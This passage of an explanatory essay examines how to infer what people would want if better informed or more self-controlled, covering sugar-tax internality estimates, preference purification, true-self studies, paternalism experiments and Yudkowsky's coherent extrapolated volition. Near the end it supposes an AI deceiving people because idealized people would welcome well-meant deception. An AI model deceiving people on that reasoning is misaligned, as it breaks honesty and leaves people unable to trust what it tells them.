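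A health risk alone doesn't count as an internality. Someone who understands what sugary drinks do to her health but enjoys them enough to accept the risk isn't making a mistake. In a companion article, *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019), the same economists admit to a tension in measuring internalities. Economists normally learn what people want by assuming that they choose in their own interest, but researchers who measure internalities doubt this. They therefore have to decide which choices to trust, and that decision "requires assumptions".

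The data come from a panel of about 60,000 households that scan their groceries at home. In 2017, Allcott and colleagues surveyed adults in about 18,000 of these households. They measured knowledge with 28 questions about nutrition, such as which of several yoghurts contains the least sugar. The average score was about 70 per cent. They measured self-control by asking how much people agreed that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should". The answer "not at all" scored 1, "somewhat" two thirds, "mostly" one third and "definitely" 0.

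These measures alone aren't enough to tell mistakes from tastes, because people who know little about nutrition may also love cola. Allcott and colleagues therefore asked people how much they liked the taste of various drinks, leaving health aside, and how important it was to them to stay healthy. They then compared households in the same county that had similar tastes, concern for health, income, education and other characteristics. Of these households, the ones with more knowledge and more self-control bought fewer sugary drinks.

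The next step was to imagine a consumer without either defect. For knowledge, Allcott and colleagues used the average score of the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the survey, which was 92 per cent. For self-control, they used the score of someone who answers "not at all". We can write the prediction for each household as

ln *s*\* = ln *s* − *a*(0.92 − *k*) − *b*(1 − *c*)

Here *s* is what the household buys now and *s*\* is what it would buy at the benchmark. The household's scores for knowledge and self-control are *k* and *c*, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly purchases fall as each score rises.

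Take a household that buys 100 litres a year, has a knowledge score of 0.70 and says it "somewhat" drinks more than it should. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.3, which are invented figures, raising its knowledge lowers ln *s* by 0.22 and raising its self-control lowers it by another 0.10. With the total reduction of 0.32, the household would buy about 73 litres a year.

With the real estimates, Allcott and colleagues predict that the average household would buy 31 per cent fewer sugary drinks. The figure was 37 per cent when they used what people said they drank, which includes drinks away from home. Purchases were predicted to fall more in households with incomes below $10,000 (37 per cent) than in those above $100,000 (27 per cent). So after the correction, people would still drink most of what they drink now. An extrapolator that took away all sugary drinks would be further from these predicted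 wishes than one that left people alone.

It is harder to say how much of the fall comes from each cause. In the invented household, better knowledge cuts consumption by 20 litres if it comes first, but by only about 18 if it comes after better self-control. Allcott and colleagues also found that the two interact, and suggest that people may need to know about the harm before they can believe that they "should" drink less. Like the man with undiagnosed diabetes, these people may need both corrections at once. When the economists left self-control out of the analysis, knowledge appeared to matter more, because people who have one tend to have the other. Any split between ignorance and weak self-control would therefore depend partly on the method of calculation.

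The overall estimate depends on several assumptions. Allcott and colleagues consider the weakest to be that, among households that look alike in the survey, those with more knowledge or self-control don't also happen to want fewer sugary drinks. This was easier to believe about aspirin, since two packets with the same active ingredient differ much less than cola and water do. Knowledge and self-control looked more important when the analysis didn't adjust for tastes, income and education, so it clearly needs those adjustments. Leaving out age, race, family size and some other characteristics made little difference. That is reassuring, but a taste the survey didn't measure could still explain part of the result.

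The question about self-control has its own problem, because it asks about the behavior the study is trying to explain. Someone who never touches cola can hardly say that she drinks it more often than she should. Suppose two people have equally weak wills but only one of them likes sweet drinks. That person will buy more and probably report less self-control, and the questions about taste may not fully capture their difference in taste. People may also mean different things by "should". One might mean that he regrets his last can, and another that he would drink less in an ideal life with more money and less stress.

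Careless answers, by contrast, would make self-control look less important than it is. Allcott and colleagues checked this in households where both adults answered the survey. They used one adult's answers to correct for noise in the other's, which made self-control look considerably more important.

The benchmark depends on three further assumptions. The first is that someone who scores 92 per cent on a quiz is well enough informed. The second is that each extra point of knowledge or self-control reduces purchases by the same proportion, which fits the data reasonably well. The third is that no other kind of mistake matters. If people also misjudge their future tastes, or don't think about their health while shopping, the true gap could be larger than 31 per cent.

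An experiment could avoid some of these problems by teaching people about nutrition and seeing what they buy. Allcott and colleagues mention a review that found such programmes had limited effects. That may be because ignorance has little to do with how much people drink, or because the lessons were too brief and people forgot them. The 31 per cent is therefore best read as a prediction about people who had always known what dietitians know, and giving people a leaflet would probably have a much smaller effect.

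In their main calculation, Allcott and colleagues recommend a tax of 1.42 cents an ounce. In a companion article, they calculate that it would be only about 0.4 cents if people made no mistakes and the tax had to cover only the costs that drinkers impose on others. Most of the recommended tax therefore depends on a judgement about what people would want if they were better informed and had more self-control.

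### Whether there is a preference underneath

The estimate for sugary drinks assumes that each household has a definite amount it would buy if it made no mistakes. An experiment with coffee mugs makes this assumption harder to accept. As Infante and colleagues describe it, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. They gave each student in a second group a mug, then asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, but the median value they put on the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second.

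The usual explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. Being told "this is yours" rather than "you may have this" hardly seems a good reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, so it looks as though someone has made a mistake. But we can't tell which group is wrong, so we don't know which way to correct the difference. If the mug is really worth $3.12 to a typical student, the sellers ask for $4 too much; if it is worth $7.12, the choosers value it at $4 too little; and if it is worth something in between, both groups are wrong.

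An electricity bill shows which of two tariffs is cheaper, but nothing similar shows what a mug is worth to someone. Asking which choice would make the student happier may not help either, because people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

Some economists would try to calculate the answer. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to earlier questions about risky treatments, but they are inconsistent. The economists would first describe the answers with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, in which people can feel losses more strongly than gains and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. They would then remove these two features and use what remains to choose the treatment.

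If we did the same with the mugs, we would remove the extra weight on losses and get $3.12, the choosers' figure. But we get this answer only if we assume the extra weight is an error. Someone could equally say that the choosers made the mistake, because they failed to imagine how fond of the mug they would become. That theory fits the students' answers just as well, and it would support a figure closer to $7.12.

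Infante and colleagues make a similar objection about Allais's gambles. Many people care more about the difference between a certain million and a 99 per cent chance of at least a million than about the difference between an 11 and a 10 per cent chance of winning. Bleichrodt and colleagues' method would correct this as if these people had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter has told them the probabilities, and if we asked how likely they were to win nothing from the 99 per cent gamble, they would correctly say 1 per cent. They have no false belief to correct, unlike the man who bet on tails.

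Leonard Savage changed his own mind about these gambles. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prizes, and noticed that 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose. He ignored those and asked himself whether he would exchange a certain prize for a ten-in-eleven chance of one five times as large. He wouldn't, so he changed the earlier answer that conflicted with this. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that he used a third preference to settle a conflict between the first two. If he had trusted one of the others more, he could have become consistent in the opposite way. His reflection may have created a preference rather than uncovered one he already had.

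They conclude that preference purification treats each of us as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, we could learn what the agent wants by removing the effects of inattention, bad arithmetic and weak will. But economists have never explained how this agent thinks or why it would have an answer to every question. Kahneman made a related criticism in the 1990s, arguing that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

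Kahneman later distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow system is the missing rational agent. It evolved later and seems to help the fast system when that system gets into difficulty, so we have no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. A person's liking for mugs, for example, has to come from something other than careful arithmetic about them.

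The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book supplied the phrase "preference purification", gives the idea a better foundation. On his account, Jill prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks bears on its value. This makes preferences more like judgements than feelings, so they can be mistaken. If Jill agrees that position on the counter has no bearing on the value of cake or fruit, she can't soundly judge that cake is better than fruit when the cake is at the front and worse when it is at the back. Hausman treats preferences as evidence about a person's welfare, and purifying them as a way to improve that evidence. He doesn't claim that satisfying someone's preferences is the same as making their life go well.

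Infante and colleagues accept much of this but reply that sound reasoning may rule out contradictory rankings without always producing a ranking, as Hausman himself agrees. If SuperReasoner can't rank the cake and the fruit and takes whichever is nearer, he hasn't contradicted himself, because he never judged the nearer one more valuable. If we insisted that he rank them, he would have to make up a ranking, and we would have no reason to say it had been hidden in ordinary Joe all along.

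A defender of purification could give up the inner agent and treat consistency as a standard for judging a person's attitudes as a whole. We can point out that two of someone's beliefs can't both be true without knowing how they reason or assuming that part of them reasons perfectly. This approach seems right, and it fits the experiments in which students revised their inconsistent gambles. But consistency alone doesn't determine which attitude should change. A student who would sell her mug for no less than $7.12, but would have chosen $4 over the same mug an hour earlier, could remove the conflict by changing either answer.

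Her other attitudes may help. Suppose she also says that she never drinks coffee, that her cupboard is full, and that she thinks it silly to cling to things just because she was given them. These attitudes are her own, and they support the lower figure. Another student might say that she grows attached to her possessions and is glad that she does, which supports the higher one. An extrapolator that could question both students might rightly correct them in opposite directions, but one that saw only their prices could not. If a third student said that she didn't much care about the mug, there might be nothing more to find out.

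Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest way to describe what an economist or doctor does when a decision can't wait. They compare it to fitting people into a model of unemployment in which every worker has one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to assign each of them one, but she doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. A doctor can likewise make an unconscious patient's inconsistent answers consistent in order to choose a treatment. She should admit that she relied on her own view of how to decide under risk, and not claim to have found out what the patient truly wanted.

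With the mugs, an extrapolator can often avoid even that. Suppose a student's two prices for her mug are $3.12 and $7.12. Whichever price the extrapolator uses, it should sell the mug if a collector offers $10 and keep it if he offers $2. It has to choose between the prices only if the offer falls between them, and even then it can ask the student if she is in the next room.

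## Where the extrapolator's own values enter

A student can say what her own mug is worth to her, but people facing bigger choices often want help because they can't decide. Suppose Nadia, a 34-year-old nurse, is offered a two-year post abroad that she has long wanted. Her father lives near her and has early dementia. She means to go, but she feels guilty and wishes she didn't feel that way. A friend tries to work out what she would choose if she knew more, thought better and were closer to the person she wishes to be.

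### Settings that the person's wants leave open

The friend has to make at least four decisions before he can begin:

| Decision | A setting that might lead her to stay | A setting that might lead her to go |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to supply, and how vividly | A film of a patient with advanced dementia asking for his daughter | Figures on the health of family carers and the quality of local care homes |
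| How long she should think | A year, with her family to talk to | A quiet week on her own |
| Which of two conflicting wants to strengthen | Her wish to be a devoted daughter | Her wish to stop being ruled by guilt |
| In what order to apply the corrections | Facts first, then feelings | Feelings first, then facts |

A sensible adviser could defend any of these. The friend can't work out which to use from Nadia's behaviour because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which of her feelings are mistakes.

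The order of the corrections can decide the answer by itself. Suppose going is worth 6 to Nadia and staying is worth 5, of which 3 comes from guilt, so she currently goes. The friend plans to make two corrections. He will show her the film, which adds 2 to the value of staying, and he will remove her guilt if she wants to be rid of it.

If the friend takes away Nadia's guilt first, staying falls to 2, and the film then raises it to 4. She is sad about her father, arranges good care for him and goes. If the friend shows her the film first, staying rises to 7. The film also makes her see her guilt as part of loving her father, so she no longer wants to lose it. The friend leaves it alone, and she stays.

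She has seen the same film in both cases, and at each step the friend has respected her wishes about her own feelings. If he asked her today which order she prefers, she would probably want the guilt removed first because she hates it, but after the film she would be glad that he had not removed it. If he has his own views about what daughters owe their fathers, he will probably think one of these answers is wiser.

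### Why improve anyone's wants?

If there were a right answer about what Nadia should do, whatever she wanted, the friend would at least know what the settings were for. He would choose the ones that helped her to see it. The philosopher David Enoch built an objection on this thought in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out and answers. Enoch's target is subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because she wants them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

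1. According to subjectivists, a person's wants make things good for her. They aren't evidence of some goodness that was there already.
2. Subjectivists who appeal to improved wants, rather than actual ones, need a reason for doing so. More plausible answers aren't reason enough, because someone could devise many different theories that gave the same answers.
3. The natural reason for improving conditions is to detect something more reliably. People charge the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows.
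4. If the reading on the watch made it that time, no reading could be wrong, and this reason for charging the battery would disappear.
5. By the first premise, wants are like that second watch. A subjectivist therefore can't give the natural reason for improving them.
6. Subjectivists do have a reason to stick with actual wants, because the attraction of their view is that a person's good has to suit her as she is.

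Enoch concludes that subjectivists have no good reason to improve people's wants, unless they secretly believe in a value that the improved wants would detect. He considers the reply that we all do something similar in everyday life, as when we try to picture a job properly before accepting it. He thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to get right. He makes an exception for philosophers who say that ordinary talk about value is confused and offer a better concept to replace it. Sobel points out that this exception is large, since Brandt and Railton both offered their theories with that aim.

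Fred's friend can help him choose a box without answering Enoch's objection. The diamond is in box B whatever Fred wants, so the friend has the same reason to correct Fred's belief as to charge a watch, which is to make it accurate. The objection matters when the extrapolator wants to improve someone's intrinsic desires, meaning their desires for things for their own sake.

Sobel replies that even if value depends on wants, improved conditions can help people detect ordinary facts about what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish for it, even though she would love it if she tried it. A want that rests on a false picture, like the wish to marry an incompatible sweetheart, is not fully a want for the real thing. A subjectivist who gives more authority to informed wants therefore still bases value on wants, and only makes sure that they are wants for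 the options as they really are.

He also disputes the sixth premise. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because better-informed tastes wouldn't really be her own. If only actual wants could connect a person with her good, we would have to count them all, including cravings she disowns. He doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they liked, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want that the standard would be poorly suited to that purpose.

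This seems a good answer for knowledge. It gives Nadia's friend a reason, whichever choice he favours, to find out what the post abroad would be like and what the next two years would be like for her father. But knowing this accurately wouldn't settle whether her guilt should count, how long she should think, or how much self-control to give her. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't be relied on to give an accurate forecast. So the answer defends "knew more" against Enoch's objection, but "more the people we wished we were" needs a separate defence.

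The obvious defence is that Nadia herself wants to be free of guilt. This appeals to one of her actual wants, as subjectivists like to do, but she would lose that want if she watched the film first.

Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have gone wrong by overlooking that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. Nadia's case at least partly supports him. Giving her an accurate picture of her options is different from deciding which of her feelings should take priority, and a reason to do the first isn't automatically a reason to do the second.

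### When improved selves part company

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess had long been that what is valuable, relative to a person, is whatever an improved version of that person would value. His doubts start from a comparison with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to make paperclips, and whose programmers wrote that goal in one place in its code. They could make the robot smarter and better informed, then check that place to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. But they wouldn't need to improve the robot to learn its goal, because they could read the code.

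People's wants, beliefs and habits of thought are mixed together, and imagining improved versions of people is meant to extract a definite set of values from the mixture. If Carlsmith is right, Nadia's friend can't identify the correct procedure by checking which one leaves her values unchanged, because she may have no definite values until he has used some procedure. Infante and colleagues had a similar doubt about the preferences that economists hope to find beneath people's errors.

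Some procedures for extrapolating a person's values end with someone very different from the person who started. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This self can't explain the appeal in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. He says it is a little like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have discovered something precious, or his values may have gone badly wrong, and it is hard to say what would make either description true.

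A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that reading it would convert her and that she would then think she had changed for the better. Her prediction doesn't settle whether she should read the book, or whether an extrapolator should have her improved self read it.

There might still be one right procedure. Giving a person all the facts looks the least arbitrary, since she would then have nothing left to learn, but versions of Nadia who learned everything in different orders might end up wanting different things. And if the facts she has now don't settle how much ambition should count against duty, Carlsmith sees no reason why the rest would.

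Nadia's present wishes about how to make decisions might do better. For example, she may trust what she thinks after a good night's sleep and distrust what she thinks after talking to her sister. But people can be as torn about how to decide as about what to do. And if these wishes always settled the matter, Nadia could never discover that one of them was a mistake. People sometimes abandon their favourite method of deciding when it implies they should give up something they love.

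The friend might then ask how an improved Nadia would want him to improve her. This is circular, because he would already have to know which improved Nadia to ask. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help, because even a bad procedure can easily meet that requirement. For example, someone could brainwash Nadia into caring only about paperclips and being grateful for the brainwashing.

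Carlsmith concludes that these possible selves are best thought of as advisers, and that only the person's own choice gives any of them authority. Even if every procedure led to the same improved self, she could still reject it. He compares this view with existentialism, a philosophy that emphasises how people make themselves by choosing.

The first part of this argument shows only that improved selves could disagree. How much they do disagree is partly an empirical question, and Carlsmith allows that they might largely converge. Even if they don't, he thinks hardly any of his plausible selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to that would still be a mistake. The evidence from experiments on reflection is mixed. Students' choices between gambles became slightly more stable when they reconsidered them, but philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases still depended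 on which case came first.

Appealing to the person's own choice has a drawback too. Nadia would be choosing among her advisers with the same limited knowledge and the same guilt that made her want advice. Carlsmith would say that she can only choose as she is now, and that she is partly making a decision, which can't be true or false. That may be right about Nadia, who can listen to her friend's account of both orders and then decide. But it weakens her friend's position, because he can tell her what several versions of herself would say but can't claim that one of them already speaks for her.

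How much this matters also depends on how unsure she is about duty and ambition. If she has no firm convictions, she has little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection. But if she already cares deeply about her father, she could lose a commitment she thinks worth fighting for, and might reasonably agree only to a process she trusts to preserve it.

### What observers find in other people

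An extrapolator may have room to use their own values, and psychologists have tested whether people do this. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how people identify someone's "true self", meaning who they think that person is deep down.

In the first study, people read about someone who had changed for the better or for the worse, such as a neglectful father who became caring or a caring father who became neglectful. They then judged how far the change reflected his true self. People were more likely to say this of good changes than of bad ones.

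This result alone doesn't prove that the readers were wrong. Perhaps reformed fathers are glad of the change more often than lapsed ones are, and the readers knew it. The second study is stronger evidence, because its readers disagreed about what was good, and their own moral values affected which behaviour they took to express the other person's true self. If a liberal and a conservative read the same description of a man and find opposite true selves in him, they can't both be right about him.

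The third study concerned people in conflict with themselves. In one version, a man believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. In another, he believed that there was nothing wrong with it but felt an aversion that he was trying to overcome. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to find his true self in whichever part of him accepted same-sex relationships, whether a feeling or a belief. This matters for the third of the friend's decisions because these readers seem to have favoured whichever side they agreed with. If people generally trusted reflective beliefs over feelings, or feelings over beliefs, an extrapolator could state that rule and apply it to everyone.

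Lee and Feldman (2025) have since repeated the first two studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. It was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the study's plan before seeing any results. The peer-review service, PCI RR, gave it the highest grade for protection against bias because no data existed at that point.

FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, records this one as successful and compares the original and replicated effect sizes for the first study. It uses partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers associated with whether a change was good or bad, after setting aside other influences in the analysis. When people had to choose between answers, this share was 0.39 in the original study (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). The intervals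 don't overlap, so the original study probably overestimated the effect. But the replicated effect is still above 0.14, which psychologists conventionally treat as the threshold for a large effect.

Lee and Feldman also asked how much people thought society approved of each behaviour. People saw behaviour with more social approval as somewhat closer to the true self. Most of the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21 in the first study, and they ran from 0.10 to 0.30 in the second. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation, so people were mostly not just reporting what they thought society approved of. To the extent that they were, they judged the man by their neighbours' standards rather than by his or their own.

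Words that sound purely psychological are open to the same influence. When experimenters keep the facts about someone's beliefs, desires and emotions the same and change only whether an outcome is morally good or bad, people give different answers about whether he values it. In another experiment, liberals and conservatives explained support for the rival ideology more by people's surroundings and less by the people themselves. An extrapolator with this habit would tend to attribute views he dislikes to a bad upbringing or misleading news and therefore correct them, while leaving the views he shares untouched.

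None of these people had to say what someone would want after learning and thinking more, or had any power over him. An experiment in Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels's *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021) came closer to that situation. Some participants, called choice architects, decided which options other participants, called choosers, would have. The options were sums of money payable at different dates, and the less patient options paid less money, but sooner.

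Choice architects often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and they believed this made the choosers better off. Present bias can't justify all of these removals, because choice architects removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future. When one payment was immediate, present bias could be a justification, since someone who would regret taking the early money might be grateful not to have the option.

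Suppose a chooser can have €10 in one week or €12 in two, and her present-bias factor, β, is 0.7. Present bias reduces what the payments are worth to her today to €7 and €8.40, which is the same proportion for both, so it doesn't change which one she prefers. If she still prefers the earlier payment, the reason is ordinary impatience or a circumstance such as rent due in ten days. A choice architect who steers her to the later payment is then overriding her taste or ignoring her circumstances rather than protecting her from temptation.

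The experiment also compared two ways in which choice architects might project themselves onto others. They might remove options that they give in to but wish they could resist, assuming that others have the same weakness, or they might want others to live up to the ideals they hold for themselves. Their choices fitted the second pattern. Those who intervened in the laboratory were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

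Patience about modest sums of money is a narrow subject, and people might be more careful with a friend's career than with a stranger's payment. Still, the choice architects thought they were helping, as most extrapolators would, and they evidently did not ask what the chooser's own ideals were.

### Rules for reading inconsistent choices

When choices vary with the situation, an economist can't avoid this problem by relying on what people choose and ignoring what anyone thinks of those choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) explain why in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*.

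They begin with a modest rule they call normative individualism. One option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one situation. If she would choose it in every situation, it is better for her. This keeps the economist close to the person's own choices. But the rule doesn't determine which option is better when she chooses one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, which is when she is most likely to need help.

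Two further rules could fill the gap. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that whatever a person chooses in a situation is best for her in that situation. Context-independence is the principle that what is best for her doesn't change with irrelevant features of the situation. Both sound reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose she picks *x* over *y* when a form is worded one way and *y* over *x* when it is worded another way. Consumer sovereignty implies that *x* is better for her with the first wording and *y* with the second, while context-independence implies that the same option is better with both. The economist has to give up one of the rules, and the person's choices don't show which.

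An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how often this could matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. Of the 152 people who read this description, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under one programme, while the other offered a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Although the programmes were the same in both descriptions, only 22 per cent of the second group chose the certain one.

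If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have been cautious with the first wording and bold with the second. Context-independence implies that one of those attitudes is an error, but not which one. An economist who thinks public officials should avoid gambling with lives will naturally say that the second wording misleads people.

Deciding which features "don't matter" also requires a judgment. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter who supports a politician called Smith without knowing that Smith's team has artificially increased his visibility on social media. An economist may think this manipulation should count against Smith because it shows he can't be trusted. The voter might learn of it and regard it as ordinary campaigning. If the economist corrects the vote without asking the voter, she relies on her own view of what matters in a politician.

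Lecouteux and Mitrouchev compare the main methods that economists have proposed for such cases. Each method requires some decision of this kind:

| Method | What the economist has to decide |
|---|---|
| Count only the choices that don't conflict or look suspect | Which choices are suspect |
| Work out what the person would choose without biases | Which influences are biases, and whether unbiased choices would be consistent |
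| Measure attitudes to risk in simple laboratory tasks and judge insurance purchases by them | Whether people's laboratory choices are a better guide than their other ones |
| Offer people more opportunities and don't judge what they choose | Whether any choice should count as a mistake |
| Add up how people feel from moment to moment | Whether those feelings matter more than how people remember them later |

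Some of these decisions are more troubling than others. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who developed the method that uses laboratory tasks, openly present the resulting standard as the economist's own starting assumption, and apply it for clients who have asked for advice. Kahneman at first defended adding up people's momentary feelings, even for people who would not describe themselves as happier as a result, but later thought that remembered satisfaction might matter more. Robert Sugden also makes a judgement when he declines to call any choice a mistake, although his method of offering opportunities looks the most neutral because nobody overrules anybody. His judgement is hard to accept when an addict says he is making a mistake, or when a shopper buys more because the supermarket has scented the air.

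Putting a person's conflicting choices to a vote wouldn't always remove the problem. Suppose Nadia after the film, Nadia after a good night's sleep and Nadia after talking to her sister are three voters with different rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that many such paradoxes also apply within a single person if we treat her in different situations as different people. If Nadia can only go or stay, a simple majority vote among her possible selves would meet all of Arrow's conditions. But if she could also go for one year instead of two, any voting procedure would break at least one condition, and someone would have to choose which.

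One response is to stop expecting a single answer. An essay on a London School of Economics blog argues that the basic desires behind our preferences, such as the desire for health or for tasty food, are often vague, and that there may be several acceptable ways of trading them off. Someone who trades them off differently on different days has not necessarily made a mistake on any of those days. The essay therefore recommends accepting each of a person's inconsistent choices unless there is a specific reason, such as a false belief, to think it was a mistake. This presumption is also a value judgement, but people who disagree about what others should choose could share it.

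Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, called consumer autonomy, which is meant to respect people's choices while allowing that some of them are errors. They also advise economists to spend more effort on specifying what counts as an error and less on defining welfare in advance. That advice suits Nadia's friend. He can probably get her to agree that it would be an error to believe the local care homes are worse than they are, but he is much less likely to get her to agree to a definition of a good life.

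### A value judgement is not always a takeover

Some value judgement seems unavoidable once an extrapolation goes beyond cases like Fred's. That doesn't imply the much stronger claim that the result is only ever what the extrapolator wants, presented as the other person's wish.

A vegetarian has to order dinner for a colleague whose train is delayed. She decides that he should know how the restaurant's suppliers treat their cattle, that a plain description is fairer than a film, and that a few minutes' thought is enough for a dinner. All three decisions reflect her judgement of what is reasonable. She then works out that he would still want the steak, and orders it, although she wishes he wouldn't eat meat. Her values helped to choose the procedure, but the answer, which she dislikes, came from facts about him.

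The person's own wants can also rule out most of what an extrapolator might like to recommend. Suppose Nadia's friend thinks she should give up nursing and join his business. If she would refuse both before and after the film, even without her guilt, then no reasonable setting favors the move, and by the rule of normative individualism he couldn't claim it was better for her. The settings decide between going and staying because she has strong wants on both sides.

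Giving two extrapolators with opposed values the same settings could therefore distinguish the two claims. If they reach the same answer about Nadia, their values have affected it only through the settings. If each finds that she would want what he would want in her place, the stronger claim is true of them. The experiments on true selves and paternalism come closest to the second outcome, but their participants had no procedure to follow. The experiments show what people tend to do when they rely on their own sense of what is good for someone, and better methods may overcome that tendency.

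The weaker claim can still turn into the stronger one if the extrapolator sees the answers before he fixes the settings. Four decisions with two options each give sixteen combinations. A friend who believes that daughters should look after their fathers needs only one of these to end with Nadia staying at home. He can then present that one and defend every step, and she will have no way of knowing about the other fifteen. Sobel notes that a fair ice-cream tasting can be double-blind, so that not even its designer is looking for the answer they want. A friend who has known Nadia for years will almost certainly have some idea of what she will say, but he could fix the settings before working out their results, or show her all sixteen results.

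Her father, by contrast, will become less able to say how anyone should work out what he wants as his illness advances, and showing him sixteen results won't help. Nadia may know that he always distrusted hurried decisions, or that he hated it when people spared him bad news, and she can set those parts of the procedure as he would have. Where she doesn't know what he would have chosen, she will have to use her own judgement. She may still conclude that he would want to stay in his own house, even if she would worry less if he were in a care home.

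## Methods meant to keep the extrapolator's values out

When Nadia works out what her father would want, she can leave some of the decisions to him by using his own views about how to decide. Yudkowsky uses the same idea in his definition of coherent extrapolated volition, where he asks that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Other writers have tried to keep the extrapolator's values out in other ways, such as trusting only the choices that never conflict, or correcting nobody's preferences.

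### Letting people's wishes set the procedure

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would first work out which of a person's desires that person wants it to count. If Fred hates Steve, for example, it would check whether Fred wants that hatred included before working out what Fred wants. It would then work out what procedure people would like it to follow, and replace the programmers' procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "initial dynamic", with that one. If people turned out not to want an AI acting on their extrapolated wishes, it should turn itself into something they do want or shut down.

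Using a wiser self's definition of wisdom to decide what "wiser" means is circular, like asking an improved Nadia how to improve her. Yudkowsky agrees, but he thinks an AI could work in rounds. The programmers specify only the first improvements, such as more knowledge and faster thinking. The AI predicts what people with those improvements would mean by wisdom, improves them by that definition, and repeats the process until the definition stops changing.

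This method removes the extrapolator's opinion about what daughters owe their fathers, but he still has to choose a starting procedure. Yudkowsky admits that this choice could decide the result, because different starting procedures may settle on different final ones, each of them best by its own standard. Suppose one procedure has Nadia think for a year among her family and another has her think alone. The first might produce a Nadia who trusts her family's judgement, and the second a Nadia who values her independence. Each would approve of the procedure that produced her, so more rounds wouldn't make them agree. Yudkowsky doesn't mind this as long as every result is a good place to live, but someone has to decide what counts as good.

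Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks writing one's own values into the machine would be worse. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming a powerful AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle for ever. Yudkowsky considers what he would advise al-Qaeda terrorists who were building such an AI and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would tell them not to rely on their present beliefs, so he tries to follow the same advice. He therefore refuses to include a bill of rights in the starting procedure, guessing that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

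*Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", takes the opposite view and proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. This minimum is a value judgement, but one that everyone can see in advance. If an AI concluded that idealized people would welcome some well-meant deception, it would deceive people under Yudkowsky's proposal but not under this one. The paper defends the minimum by arguing that almost any goal requires these qualities to succeed, though it concedes that extrapolation might not always favour honesty and lawfulness.

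The programmers also have to decide whose wishes to count. Yudkowsky rejects starting with a procedure that gives each person their own wish separately, though it might look the most neutral, because nobody could change it later, whereas people who begin by deciding together could still choose to separate. He also worries about people whose present minds contain too little to extrapolate from. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, and someone with Alzheimer's disease may no longer want what the rest of us would call rescue. Yudkowsky would let other people's wishes have some influence in these cases, and accepts that this is wrong if strict libertarians are right.

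Arbital recommends counting everyone now alive, partly because this is a simple boundary that people could agree on. Animals and the dead could be counted later if living people would want that. In a comment on the page, a reader replies that no boundary is so obvious, because a rich person might favour weighting people by their current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations.

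*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the whole framework of CEV, arguing that it treats moral disagreements as if they all came from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Yudkowsky gives roughly these reasons for expecting people's wishes to converge. But he also allows that humankind may want nothing coherent, and says that the AI should then fail visibly instead of forcing an answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims instead at the immediate needs of many people with different goals.

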